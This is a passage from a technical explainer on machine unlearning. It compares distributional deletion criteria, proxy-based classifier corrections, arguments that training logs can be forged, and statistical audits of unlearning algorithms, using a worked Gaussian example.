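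### Knowledge that the retained data also contain

Exact deletion can leave the harmful information in place. Suppose someone had copied the faulty instrument's 100 readings into another file, so that 100 of the 900 retained measurements duplicate deleted ones. The retained measurements still average −0.2222, but the 800 sound ones average −0.5. An algorithm that produced the retained-data posterior exactly would have a KL divergence of zero, yet its estimate would be more than eight standard deviations from the one the sound data support.

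Whether this matters depends on the reason for deletion. If one person withdraws consent and another person's similar record stays in the dataset, the model may legitimately keep what it learned from the second record. But if the aim is to remove the influence of a faulty instrument, a copyrighted book or a type of abusive language, deleting only the listed examples may not be enough. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) cites evidence that language models can reproduce passages word for word even after developers remove them from the training set, because overlapping text remains.

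The paper's experiments show how much redundancy ordinary datasets contain. The researchers deleted unwanted examples at random and measured how well a newly trained model still handled that kind of data. For text-message spam, they had to delete 90% of the unwanted messages before recall fell to half its initial value. The figure was 80% for pictures of cats in CIFAR-10 and 100% for toxic comments.

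### Removing a population

Allouah and colleagues therefore set a target for the whole unwanted population. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of unwanted data, $p_2$ the distribution of data to keep, and $p$ the distribution of the edited dataset. They require

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)\ge\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon$$

The first condition keeps the edited data far from the unwanted population, and the second keeps them close to the wanted one. Both conditions compare distributions of data, whereas ε-knowledge removal compares distributions of models. In these conditions, $\varepsilon$ limits the damage to the wanted data.

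If we fit a Gaussian of variance 1 to each version of the duplicated dataset, the divergences in nats are:

| Data kept | Average | Divergence from faulty population | Divergence from sound population |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1000 measurements | 0 | 2.00 | 0.125 |
| 900, after deleting the listed readings | −0.222 | 2.47 | 0.039 |
| 800, after deleting the duplicates too | −0.5 | 3.13 | 0 |

The second row is where exact unlearning of the listed readings ends, and the criterion correctly shows that the job is unfinished.

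For Gaussians with equal variance, Allouah and colleagues found the exact trade-off between the two conditions. Write $K=\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$. Any $\alpha$ up to $K$ is free, because the edited data can match the wanted population exactly. Above that, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is

$$\varepsilon=\big(\sqrt\alpha-\sqrt K\big)^2$$

The square roots appear because the KL divergence between such Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The edited data must move past $p_2$ to get further from $p_1$ than $p_2$ is. In the example, $K$ is 3.125 nats. Requiring $\alpha=4.5$ would push the average to −1, with $\varepsilon=0.125$. The estimate would then be as far from the sound average as it was before any deletion, but in the opposite direction, so a removal target above $K$ introduces a new bias.

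A second result connects the criterion to predictions. A model that minimises log-loss on the edited data has an excess loss of at least $\alpha-\delta_1$ on the unwanted population, compared with the best possible predictor. Here $\delta_1$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of inputs without their labels. If unwanted comments look different from other comments but the same rule determines their labels, $\delta_1$ is at least $\alpha$, so the bound guarantees no excess loss and the model may still label the unwanted comments perfectly.

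The number of deletions needed depends on which examples the developer deletes. Allouah and colleagues' selective rule deletes the unwanted examples that are furthest from the average of the wanted data. In the experiments above, the best selective rule reduced the required deletions from 90% to 75% for spam, from 100% to 85% for toxic comments and from 80% to 50% for cats. The largest reduction was for two similar Gaussian populations, from 65% to 18%. After selecting the examples, the developer must still retrain the model or unlearn them, so selection complements methods like posterior shifting.

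### The same requirement as a hypothesis test

Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the two KL conditions with conditions on how well a statistical test can tell the populations apart. Their trade-off function $T(P,Q)$ gives, for each false-alarm rate, the lowest possible rate of missed detections when distinguishing $P$ from $Q$. They require

$$T(p,p_1)\le f_d,\qquad T(p,p_2)\ge f_c$$

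at every false-alarm rate. The developer chooses the benchmark curves $f_d$ and $f_c$, for example by taking the curve for two Gaussians a certain distance apart. Because the preservation condition applies at every rate, it can detect rare but telltale differences that a small KL divergence would hide.

Pandey and Kulkarni prove that their criterion implies Allouah and colleagues' version, with $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ equal to the KL divergences between the benchmark pairs. The criterion also bounds total variation distance. Suppose the removal benchmark is two Gaussians 2 standard deviations apart, and the preservation benchmark is two Gaussians 0.2 apart. The edited data have a total variation distance of at least 0.68 from the unwanted population and at most 0.08 from the wanted one. The upper bound is useful for any model, since the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by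 at most 0.08. The lower bound guarantees only that *some* score changes substantially, so a particular model's loss on the unwanted data might stay the same.

They also extend the Gaussian results to many dimensions and work out which targets are achievable for several other families, including Poisson distributions. Both random and selective deletion reach only part of the achievable region. For Gaussians, one reason is that deleting unwanted examples can bring the data back to the wanted population but not past it, so deletion can't achieve targets above $K$.

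### Guarantees about predictions

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, correct a classifier's predictions and bound how far the result is from an ideal retrained classifier. They fit two simple statistical models, or proxies, to the data: $\hat p$ for the full dataset and $\hat p_r$ for the retained part. If the original classifier gives label $y$ the probability $f(y\mid x)$, the corrected one uses

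$$q_\eta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ f(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\hat p_r(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ controls the strength of the correction. This resembles deletion by division, but it rescales the probabilities of labels instead of parameters.

Let $p_r$ be the true distribution of labels in the retained population. Dine and Furon prove that the correction does not increase the average KL divergence from $p_r$ to the classifier if $\hat p_r$ describes $p_r$ at least as well as $\hat p$ does and $\eta$ is below a limit that a simple search can find. A second bound shows that errors in the two proxies can cancel if both err in the same way. To encourage this, the method fits a separate distribution to the retained and deleted examples of each class and derives both proxies from that single fit. In experiments, the condition on the proxies sometimes failed, especially when the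 proxies were weak. A developer can test only the part of the condition that concerns retained data. If that test fails, the algorithm leaves the classifier unchanged.

This guarantee has a narrower meaning than ε-knowledge removal. It averages over inputs, as Dine and Furon stress, so it only weakly limits the error on individual examples. If one input in 10,000 resembles the deleted data and the predictions there are 5 nats from the ideal, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats. If the correction is applied on top of the old network, anyone with the weights still has the original model. Dine and Furon suggest training the correction into the weights, but their bounds apply to predictions and don't show what the new weights contain. The ideal classifier learns from the retained population, so it also has any knowledge that the deleted and retained data share.

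### The same parameters from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that someone checking these claims from outside can't tell from a model's parameters whether a particular example was in its training data. A step of gradient descent depends only on the average gradient of a small batch, and different batches can have the same average.

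In the measurement example, a batch with one faulty reading of 2 and nine sound readings averaging −0.2222 has an average of 0. Ten retained readings that also average 0 would move $\theta$ by exactly the same amount, and such batches are common. The owner of a trained model could therefore edit the training log, replacing every batch that contains a deleted example with a matching batch that doesn't, and leave all the recorded parameters unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A verifier who recomputes each step would find the log valid, within the small tolerance needed for rounding errors on different hardware.

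They conclude that any definition of unlearning based on parameters contradicts itself, because the original model already counts as a possible result of training without the deleted data, so the owner need not do anything. They also conclude that a log of retraining doesn't prove that retraining took place.

The first conclusion is too strong for a criterion that compares distributions. In the measurement example, both posteriors give some probability density to every value of $\theta$, but they differ greatly in how much. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that an owner could choose the retained batches with special probabilities, so that training on them reproduces the full-data distribution exactly. But the owner needs the deleted data to find those probabilities. Golatkar and colleagues' criterion rules out such a reference procedure by requiring the comparison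 to be independent of the deleted data. ε-knowledge removal rules it out by fixing the inference method in advance.

Thudi and colleagues' argument about verification still holds. An outsider usually sees one model, or a handful of samples, and doesn't have the retained-data posterior for comparison. They conclude that owners can make auditable claims only about the algorithm they used. A certificate therefore needs a proof that the algorithm removes the data's influence and evidence that the owner ran it. For that evidence, they suggest verifiable computation, in which a program produces a proof that it ran correctly. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes comparisons with a retrained model as generally not auditable. It instead proposes a statistical independence test on the model's outputs, and shows that passing this test while keeping the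 model useful implies approximate unlearning.

### Auditing the algorithm

An auditor can look for evidence against a claimed guarantee by running the algorithm repeatedly. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) randomly choose half of a set of candidate examples in each run, train on these and the retained data, and then unlearn the chosen half. The auditor sees only the final model and guesses which candidates were chosen. After perfect unlearning, the guesses could be no better than chance. If they are reliably better, the score can be converted by a theorem into a lower bound on the algorithm's $\epsilon$, with 95% confidence.

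The audits covered an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays. This table gives the lower bounds for three methods without a valid certificate in these settings:

| Method | Images, random deletions | Images, deletions mostly from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based step plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
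| Gradient ascent on deleted data | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

Of the methods in the table, the Hessian-based method is the most similar to posterior shifting. It multiplies the gradient on the deleted data by an approximate inverse Hessian, computed with the same kind of recursion, and then adds noise. Its proof is for convex losses, so it doesn't apply to the network, whose loss isn't convex. On random deletions, the method had the highest lower bound.

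By contrast, the audit gave bounds of about zero for the certified parameter-clipping method of Koloskova and colleagues, even with its noise set for a nominal $\epsilon$ of 100,000. An $\epsilon$ that large gives no meaningful guarantee, so the result suggests either that the method removes far more than its proof guarantees or that the audit is weak. The audit was certainly limited, since it used six batches of 750 images and, by the paper's formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would give a bound of only about 3.2. The image audits in the table used 4500 single images, which allows much higher bounds. The gap between certified and uncertified methods is probably real, since the guesses against the certified method were no better than chance, but the bounds aren't on a common scale.

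The large values refer to 2250 images deleted together, so 142.5 amounts to only about 0.06 per image, and the auditor may be unsure about any one of them. The theorem also applies only when $\delta=0$, so strictly, a high bound can't refute a certificate with a positive $\delta$.

A similar game could test a claim of ε-knowledge removal, and it would avoid the unreliable estimator in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Suppose an auditor has many processed and retrained models and finds a test that labels 70% of the processed ones as "processed", but only 30% of the retrained ones. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at least

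$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}=0.34\text{ nats}$$

With enough models to rule out luck, this would refute a claim that ε is 0.22. A failed attempt would not confirm the claim, because a better test might succeed.

The image audits in the table needed 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and 10 more to score them, each with its own training and unlearning. That is far more computation than retraining once, so these audits make sense as an occasional check on an algorithm rather than for each deletion request. They also can't show that a company used the audited algorithm on the model it deployed. Users could instead plant marked examples in their data and check whether the model still reacts to the marks after deletion, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite a 2024 study showing that a dishonest provider can manipulate such checks.

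Posterior shifting should move every sample by the same vector, which would help an auditor. Someone with the samples from before and after the deletion could confirm this immediately, and could recompute the vector from the deleted data and the remaining training set. But anyone who keeps the vector can subtract it and recover the full-data posterior. The provider would therefore have to erase the vector, the old samples and the deleted records, all of which the auditor needs. An auditor who supplies their own test data avoids this conflict, but can't confirm that any particular person's data are gone.
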